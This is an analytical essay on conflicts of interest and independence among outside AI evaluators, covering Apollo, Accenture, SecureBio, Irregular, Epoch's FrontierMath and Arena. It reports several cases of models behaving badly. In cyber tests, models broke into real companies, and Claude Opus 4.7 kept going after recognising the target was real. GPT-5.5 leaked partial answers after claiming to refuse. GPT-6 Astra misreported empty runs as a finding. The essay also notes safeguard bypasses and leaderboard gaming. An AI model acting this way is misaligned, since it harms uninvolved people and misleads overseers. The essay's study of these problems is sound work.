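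OpenAI and Apollo both rule out payment that depends on the results. This rule is fairly easy to keep, because hardly any developer would write a bonus for favorable results into a contract. The evaluator's hope of repeat business is harder to deal with.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays $200,000 for each evaluation and orders four a year. An evaluator that hopes to keep the client for three years stands to earn $2.4 million. Even if the developer made no threats, a harsh report that raised the chance of losing the client by 10 percentage points would cost the evaluator $240,000 on average, more than the fee for the report.

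The pressure is worse because only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one as a client cannot easily find another. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, which call the evaluator the "Supplier", add slightly to this pressure. They let the evaluator reuse its work for research but not commercially, so it could not sell the same findings to an insurer or an investor. They also make the terms of the agreement confidential. Those terms would normally include the price, so a reader may know that OpenAI paid an evaluator but not whether the payment was 1% of the evaluator's income or half of it.

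I would expect the effect on candour to be subtle, if there is one.

An evaluator is unlikely to falsify a result, but it might choose a milder word in the summary or not ask for an extra week to settle a doubt. Outsiders cannot see these choices, so the cases in which Apollo has been blunt are some evidence of its independence, but not proof. For example, it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it has also complained publicly that the limits on its current work at OpenAI are too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation.

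A developer can also buy an evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, as one of its first four embedded assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Unlike a nonprofit, a for-profit evaluator has investors who usually hope to sell their shares one day, and AI developers are among the most likely buyers.

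### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest paid arrangement so far is with Accenture, a consulting firm very different from Apollo. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation.

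So the $1 billion is not simply a fee. But even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) reported that Accenture had revenue of $18 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, $200 million would be roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue. Unlike a small evaluator with a few clients, Accenture could afford to lose the evaluation work.

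Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. Accenture also expected its work with newer AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses use Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would make that harder. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the evaluation investment was announced, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), so investors apparently thought the partnership was good for business.

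Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole meets the financial condition, but the staff whose jobs consist of selling and installing Claude perhaps do not. The operational condition is even harder for Accenture to meet, because it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

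Anthropic said it would fund the work directly for now, and acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better but did not yet exist. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they must report it, so Anthropic and Accenture will have to settle these questions between themselves, at least at first.

### Whether developers should pay

Someone has to pay for evaluations, and the best argument for charging developers is that they have the money. They also create the risks, so it seems fair that they bear the cost of checking for them. When a charity evaluates a commercial model for free, its donors subsidize a very rich company with money that could have funded research no developer would commission.

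Paid work can also grow with the need for evaluations, because more models and more dangers to check mean more contracts, while a donor's budget may stay the same. When Apollo relied on donations in its early years, it paid low salaries and froze hiring until more donations arrived. Some people who could earn far more at a developer will not accept a charity's wages indefinitely. A contract can also be quicker to arrange than a grant, which matters when a developer wants to release a model within weeks.

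Donations create conflicts of interest too. The money for outside evaluation comes from a small group of funders, some of whom have stakes in AI companies. An evaluator with five paying clients might be freer to annoy any one of them than a nonprofit is to annoy its only large donor. A contract payment is also easier to recognize as a conflict than a donor's hopes or a friendship.

These are strong arguments for using developers' money, but they don't show that each developer should choose its own evaluator and decide whether to hire it again. Those decisions create most of the pressure on evaluators to be less candid, and refusing payment doesn't remove that pressure. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment for six weeks of work inside OpenAI. OpenAI still covers the computing costs, approves the staff Transluce sends,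 and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

Transluce is in a better position than a paid contractor because it would lose only access, not income, if OpenAI did not invite it back. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else picked the evaluators, Apollo could still charge a market price without having to please the company it was testing, though that company would still control access.

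## Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists

Apollo can describe its scheming scenarios in detail because readers could do little harm with them. Evaluators who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's network have to be more careful about what they disclose, because a good set of questions with the correct answers would be useful to an attacker. They also need experience that most AI evaluators lack, such as years of laboratory work with viruses. Developers therefore turn to a small number of specialists, and everyone else mostly has to trust their findings.

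### SecureBio and its virology test

The main specialist in biology is SecureBio, a nonprofit with one division that tests AI models and another that is building an early warning system for outbreaks. Its best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which it published with the Center for AI Safety. According to SecureBio, the VCT has 322 questions about practical virology lab work, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and rarely write down. The questions cover methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but exclude openly hazardous material.

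Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, ahead of every expert who had taken the test. The experts worked alone, though, and in a real laboratory they could ask a colleague. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how experts do as a group, which would be a fairer comparison.

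OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-5.5 for one week, with the filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio ran automated tests, and three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the model. SecureBio's most useful finding was that the model would often say it could not help, then offer an "alternative" that contained part of the answer. On one task, it said it was refusing in every run and still scored points.

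SecureBio looked at what happened after the model refused, which helped because counting refusals alone would have made the model seem safe on that task. But its staff did not systematically try to defeat the safeguards, and they remained unsure whether a determined user could get around them.

### Who pays for the biology tests

In its review of 2025, SecureBio reported a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, and deals to license its tests to more than one developer. It also asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, and discloses this in its public reports. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum also supported the VCT through the AI Safety Fund, which means the developers' industry body helped pay for a test used on its members' models. This is less of a problem than it appears,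 because the results have mostly been alarming.

The OpenAI Foundation, whose endowment is a roughly one-quarter stake in OpenAI, has also granted $17.2 million to SecureBio's outbreak-detection division. SecureBio's AI division has its own leadership and budget, and the pending grant evidently did not stop it from publishing its criticisms of GPT-5.5.

SecureBio also gives advice on the safeguards it assesses. Its BioTIER test contains 542 prompts, which experts have sorted by whether a model should refuse or answer them. SecureBio designed the test to guide developers' decisions about refusals and training data, and also uses it to grade how well models refuse. A developer that follows the advice should therefore get a good grade, even if the advice is wrong.

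Other firms have worked on biology tests, but not always separately from SecureBio. *SecureBio*, an entry in an online index to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, lists the consulting firm Deloitte and Signature Science as SecureBio's co-developers on a set of long virology tasks. The European Commission has also chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio to supply evaluations over three years, and SecureBio's part will include adding the VCT to the Commission's assessment framework. This arrangement gives the Commission expertise quickly but no second opinion on what to measure.

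### What people can do with a model's help

Even a perfect score on the VCT would not show that a novice could make a virus with the model's help. To study that, researchers run an uplift trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without a model and measure the uplift, which is the difference in how well the two groups do.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The models may have helped with growing cells. Among participants who finished the study, about 80% of the AI group succeeded at this, compared with 62.5% of the internet group.

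Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the researchers were unlikely to detect a modest effect. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a doubling of a novice's chances.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study, found very different results. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the VCT, it raised their average score from 5.1% to 27.7%, roughly the level of an expert virologist. The exception was one long-form virology test, which showed no clear difference between the groups.

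Together, the studies suggest that models help people much more with questions about laboratory work than with doing it. A developer could make the same model look dangerous or harmless by quoting only one study. Both studies used models that are now out of date. A week of access before a release leaves no time for a new laboratory trial, so evaluators have to estimate the danger mostly from test scores and conversations.

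### Tests that outsiders cannot read

Some of the secrecy around these tests makes the evaluator more independent. A developer that could see the questions could train its model to answer them, or to refuse only those questions. SecureBio therefore keeps some questions to itself, withholds the solutions to other questions in its private tests, and gives companies only overall scores.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a more technical safeguard. Google and several partners tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

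Neither method lets the public check the work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a version of the model, apparently without its usual safeguards, found a way past certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. In SecureBio's judgment, the technique would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to use. Readers can't assess that judgment without knowing the technique, but publishing the technique would be much worse than leaving the judgment unchecked.

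System cards usually contain even less information. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI gave SecureBio's evaluation less than a page. SecureBio publishes its own reports partly so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but its rules do not let them remove unfavorable results. Epoch AI has pointed out that outsiders can study example questions from public benchmarks but have too little information to interpret most other tests of biological risk.

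Governments could check work that evaluators cannot publish. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GPT-5.5 on biology. But government testers need the developer's cooperation too. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to give the UK AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), it then could not properly test whether OpenAI's final version had fixed the problem.

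### Irregular and simulated attacks

In cybersecurity, several developers have relied on Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs. Unlike SecureBio, it has venture investors. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, at a reported valuation of $450 million. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it has the same reasons as Apollo to avoid upsetting a large customer.

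Irregular's most elaborate tests simulate a whole company network. The model receives an objective, such as helping a malicious employee reach data the employee is not authorized to see, and must work through many stages on its own. These tests can show whether a model can plan, recover from dead ends and combine its skills over hundreds of steps, whereas a single hacking puzzle measures only one skill. The result depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real company, and outsiders cannot inspect the simulation.

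Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company typically runs thousands of simulations before a release and has about 48 to 72 hours to do so. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also mentions Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm that attacks leading models before release to find their weaknesses.

### Who ran the tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models broke into real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which Anthropic had identified in July as Irregular. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no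 internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it.

Other developers' models had also got outside the test environment during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Meta confirmed a case in August, and that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

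Organizations other than Irregular were also behind such incidents in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in one of its own tests, and some of them acted against real people and services. The Hugging Face break-in arose from OpenAI's own benchmark runs, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

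Irregular built the faulty environments, but its clients share some of the responsibility. Anthropic's prompt contained the false statement about internet access and set no limits on where Claude could search. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledged that either could have checked the connection or read the logs more carefully. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all."

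Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic described three incidents in three different scenarios. The two companies may be counting differently, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the tests.

### What testers owe to everyone else

Irregular argues that the problem was hard to spot. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were already full of attacks the models were supposed to attempt. This is a fair explanation for missing one bad run, but a much weaker excuse for leaving the internet connected. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that this was a matter of "basic control measures."

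EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that, according to Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, the company corrected the error the same day. But the first known incident was in January, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed anything until Anthropic's review in July. A turnaround of two or three days cannot have left much time to check the set-up or read logs, and developers' release schedules are a likely reason for the hurry.

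The oversight was also a failure of evaluation. Developers hire outside testers to find dangerous behaviour before release, and these logs showed models attacking real companies. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Irregular wrote that the incident with the shared name revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour, because most leading models could easily have broken into such a poorly defended site. That is a good argument about the models' skill, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that the company was real. Anthropic had also leaned towards an operational explanation at first, but after a longer investigation it called the model's conduct reckless and found that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic therefore judged its own models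 more harshly than Irregular had in its published account.

Defenders of specialist firms can argue that the firms depend on their reputations. Irregular had reason to act quickly, and Semafor reported that the company cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that they looked forward to working with Irregular again. This may have been politeness, but a developer that wants realistic attack simulations within three days has few other firms to choose from.

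The UK institute's case shows that greater independence would not have prevented these accidents. A cybersecurity evaluator's mistake, unlike most mistakes by financial auditors, can lead to a break-in on a stranger's computer, because the work involves running a capable AI attacker with its safeguards off. The evaluator therefore has a duty of care to people who never agreed to take part.

Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, verify the block before each evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor runs as they happen. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

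These rules are sensible, but Anthropic's bind only its own partners, and the Australian document is advice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data. The evaluation tested alignment, so firms that don't test hacking skills can also face this risk.

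Evaluators also need rules on when to tell the public about incidents. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google learned of the Gemini incidents at the end of July but judged that it did not have to disclose them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). The Gemini incidents became public only in September, after a newspaper investigated. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties knew and, out of respect for its customers, timed its own report to follow their public comments.

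An evaluator has good reason to keep its test questions secret, and a hacked company may not want its name in the news. Neither reason prevents an evaluator from promptly disclosing that its tests have harmed outsiders and how many of its clients' models were involved. It is unclear whether the law would punish an evaluator that failed to do so. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's questions about whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

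## Benchmarks and leaderboards that developers pay for

SecureBio withholds part of its virology test from developers so that they can't train models on the answers. OpenAI, however, paid for and owned the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and had most of the solutions. Developers also pay the owners of leaderboards, which rank models by their scores.

A benchmark maker is an evaluator too, even if it never reads a developer's safety argument, because people act on its scores. Developers use them to sell models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, beside its predecessor's 65.7%. Investors notice scores as well, and TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* says one leaderboard, Arena, influences funding, launches and publicity. Scores also feed into safety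 decisions. METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, so an inflated or depressed score could have misled METR.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, the nonprofit that created FrontierMath, approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems, which form the core of the test. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

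Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, which *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* describes as the highlight of the announcement. A forum user, bruce, traced Epoch's first acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the version of its paper dated December 20. Epoch did not explain then that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

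The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know who was paying for them. OpenAI's demand for secrecy explains why the public did not know, but Epoch later conceded that its contract had left it free to tell the contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Some of them might have declined or asked for more money if they had known.

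Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in the discussion under the post and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on the material. One commenter urged Epoch to get this in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. An OpenAI employee said that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

OpenAI's statement covers more than the verbal agreement did, which matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. A commenter on the "debacle" post suggested that OpenAI could have used the problems to check a process reward model, which scores each step of another model's reasoning. OpenAI could also have compared several versions of o3 on FrontierMath and released the one that did best. Neither use would have broken a promise not to train on the problems. If its statement was accurate, OpenAI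 did neither, but outsiders had only the company's word for this. Epoch had no evidence that the score was false.

Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch had not finished the set when the dispute broke out. Elliot Glazer, who led the project, said he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout problems.

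Fifty problems can reveal only a large advantage. For a model that can solve 25% of such problems, the score on 50 of them has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 6 percentage points. If Epoch compared that score with the model's score on the other 250 problems, the gap would have to reach about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A company that has the questions could also pay mathematicians to solve them, though there is no sign that OpenAI did.

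Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they joined, and to publish such agreements without being asked. It kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned even harder problems. These problems are no longer much help in comparing the strongest models. Latent Space, an AI engineering publication, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath.

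### Who pays Epoch now

Epoch AI's disclosure is much better than it was in 2024. Its *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more and most paid engagements worth at least $30,000. In 2026, OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for a tool to check answers to a new set of open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind paid for an evaluation of its mathematics assistant. Epoch also evaluated models for xAI in 2025 and ran a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

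Donors still provide most of Epoch's money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Its listed gifts since 2022 total nearly $48 million, more than 90% of all donations listed with an amount. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna, so Epoch's link to their reported Anthropic stake is more direct than the one Bass alleged for METR.

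Epoch says that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a partner, and that it charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidizing its clients. The page does not give the price of any paid engagement, so readers can't tell how much Epoch would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it.

Epoch also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that these investments would give it more money if AI booms, which is when its work would matter most. This is a reasonable hedge, but an awkward one for an organization that ranks AI models. The page doesn't list the stocks. If they include Google's parent company, Epoch owns a small part of a company whose models it scores. If Epoch holds a diversified fund, any one benchmark result would barely affect the portfolio's value, but Epoch would still have a financial interest in the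 industry as a whole doing well.

### Chatbot Arena and the 27 variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank chess players and sports teams. The method gives each AI model a strength, π, and estimates the chance that model A beats model B as π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 20-point lead over another would beat it about 53% of the time.

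Visitors keep asking new questions, so a developer can't just memorize the test. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found two other ways for a developer to gain an advantage. The paper draws on several sources covering two million votes and 243 models.

Arena let developers privately test unreleased models under false names and published a score only for a model that the developer released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the period before it released Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's image leaderboard. They found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

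Large developers also received more data from Arena. Developers usually receive the questions that Arena's visitors ask their models, so a model that appears more often brings its developer more data. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of votes, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

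To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model. The version with no Arena data in its final training mix beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena. The version with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 65.9%, down from 66.5%, so the added data had mostly made the model better at Arena's kind of question. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment isn't reliable evidence about the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain but a weaker one to its direction, because Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's human rankings.

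Both Arena and the researchers had a stake in the dispute. Most of the leading researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, and they disclosed this. They began investigating after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

### What a developer gains from choosing the best score

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants. Each gets a limited number of votes, so by luck some score above their true level and others below it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 27 will on average score about two standard errors above its true level. With a standard error of 10 points, the developer gains about 20 points without improving anything.

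| Equally good variants | Expected gain, in standard errors | Gain with a 10-point error | Gain with a 5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 11 points |

Most of the score gain from testing multiple variants comes from the first ten or so, and the size of the standard error affects the gain more than whether a developer tests 27 variants or 50. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is consistent with a standard error of about 5 points.

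Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about ±20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins overlapped, so the difference was only noise. Arena was right, but the researchers' point still holds because a developer that can choose to publish the higher score benefits from noise.

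The paper's simulation is less convincing. The gain is about 50 points from 20 variants in the text, but about 100 points from ten in the summary. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena pointed out that the size of the gain depended almost entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed between variants.

Arena also argued that the gain from luck shrinks as new votes come in, since those votes played no part in the selection. If a model is selected on 3,000 votes and then receives 3,000 new ones, a 20-point advantage from luck falls to about 10. But a developer cares most about its rank on launch day, when there are few new votes. Arena agreed to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would get no label and could still expect to gain about 15 points if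 each score had a standard error of 10 points.

Real variants differ in quality, and Arena sees nothing wrong with helping a developer find the best one. But "best" here means the one that Arena's voters like most. Meta's Llama 4 entry, for example, was a version customized for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version that people could download.

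Arena denied that it had an unstated policy or favoured large companies. It said that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as it had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since the start of 2025. This answers the charge of favouritism fairly well but, as Willison noted, not the complaint about hidden scores. Arena presented its rule of publishing only the released model's score as a protection against cherry-picking, but the rule also kept readers from learning how many other variants had done worse.

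### Selling to the companies on the leaderboard

Arena became a company in April 2025, the same month Singh and colleagues published their paper. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that it raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its valuation the previous May. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that its valuation had reached $3.1 billion by October.

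Arena makes its money by selling developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with its visitors. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) puts the service's annualized revenue at $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so a dissatisfied developer can cut its spending quickly.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as firms such as Scale AI and Mercor, which sell human feedback that developers use to improve their models. Arena therefore helps its customers learn what its voters like, then ranks their models by those voters' preferences. An examination board that sold private tutoring would have a similar conflict of interest. A developer that can't afford Arena's analysis may fall behind on the leaderboard even if Arena counts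 every vote honestly.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses evidence from before Arena launched this service, so it can't show whether Arena favours paying customers. Altering votes would be reckless, because the ranking's reputation makes the analysis worth buying. But a commercial interest could still influence how often Arena shows each model, when it retires old ones and which new rankings it creates. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, meant to measure how far AI deviates from human values in real use, so it now has the same conflict of interest in a subject much closer to safety.

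Scale AI moved in the opposite direction, from selling training data to running leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that such a company may favour its customers even when everyone acts in good faith, because the people who write the training data have the same tastes as the people who grade the models. The researchers simulated two data companies, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each company wrote 10,000 answers to train its client's model, and then both judged the two clients' models on 805 questions.

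Claude preferred its own client's model 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that model 49% of the time and its own client's model 51%. Both judges saw the same answers, so a difference in quality can't explain why they disagreed. The experiment is decent evidence that shared taste can bias a ranking, but AI models are known to favour their own style, and a varied group of human experts might show much less of this bias.

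### Unwelcome results from Epoch

Epoch's recent work shows that developers' money doesn't always buy good reviews. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standards they would apply to a colleague.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper stresses that this was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a human had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had done well enough on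 a basic charting task that Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates that work.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. The result was unfavorable to OpenAI, which was paying Epoch for other work that year. Epoch had also published Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which ranked OpenAI's model behind Anthropic's on programming.

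These results show that a benchmark maker can take developers' money and still publish results that embarrass them. Epoch chose, wrote and graded these tasks itself, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave if a developer had commissioned the test and owned the questions, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Epoch's staff also had a personal stake, since they were deciding whether a machine could do their jobs. Outside graders who didn't know which work was human would help with that conflict of interest.

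### The disclosures that were missing

Epoch would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute if it had disclosed in November 2024 that OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them and could see the solutions. It had agreed not to disclose this without permission, so it needed to negotiate the right to do so before accepting the money. It could have told the mathematicians at any time that an AI company was sponsoring the work. OpenAI could also have noted beside o3's 25% score that Epoch had not yet checked it on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

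Arena's leaderboard did not show how many variants a developer had tested, how each had scored, or whether the ranked model was the one available to the public. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and suggest a limit of three private variants at a time. Developers might then test less, because a weak early version would embarrass them. Publishing only the number of variants and the count of fresh votes would burden developers less, and readers could still roughly correct for luck using the table above. Those two numbers would not have revealed that Meta's entry was a special version, which needed a separate label.

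A leaderboard owner that sells to developers should also name its customers and state each one's share of its revenue. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* proposes a "Financial Incentive Statement" for this purpose. Epoch already lists the names on its page, so it would only have to add the revenue shares.

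## What access developers give and can take away

Epoch could give GPT-6 Astra office tasks much as any customer could. But an evaluator needs the developer's agreement to test a model before its release, read its chain of thought or question the people who trained it, and the developer can usually withdraw that agreement later.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how far evaluators can reach into the model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper reports no experiments of its own, so its case for deeper access depends on the published evaluations and earlier research it surveys. It is still a useful guide to what evaluators miss when their access is too limited.

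### From the public interface to the developer's office

An evaluator with the least access uses the same public interface as everyone else. Filters and refusals can hide what the model is able to do, and request limits may leave too few runs for a reliable estimate. By the time the evaluator finds a danger, customers are already using the model.

With slightly more access, the evaluator can query the model before release. Developers often supply a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and may keep changing the model afterwards. A series of checkpoints is more useful than one because evaluators can see how a behaviour develops. Apollo needed such a series to study how OpenAI's models came to favour what their grader would reward during training.

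Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" model, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and turn off the separate filters that screen questions and answers. A poor answer about a virus is then more likely to mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Turning off a filter is not enough by itself, since GPT-5.5 still refused some of SecureBio's requests after OpenAI had disabled its biology filter.

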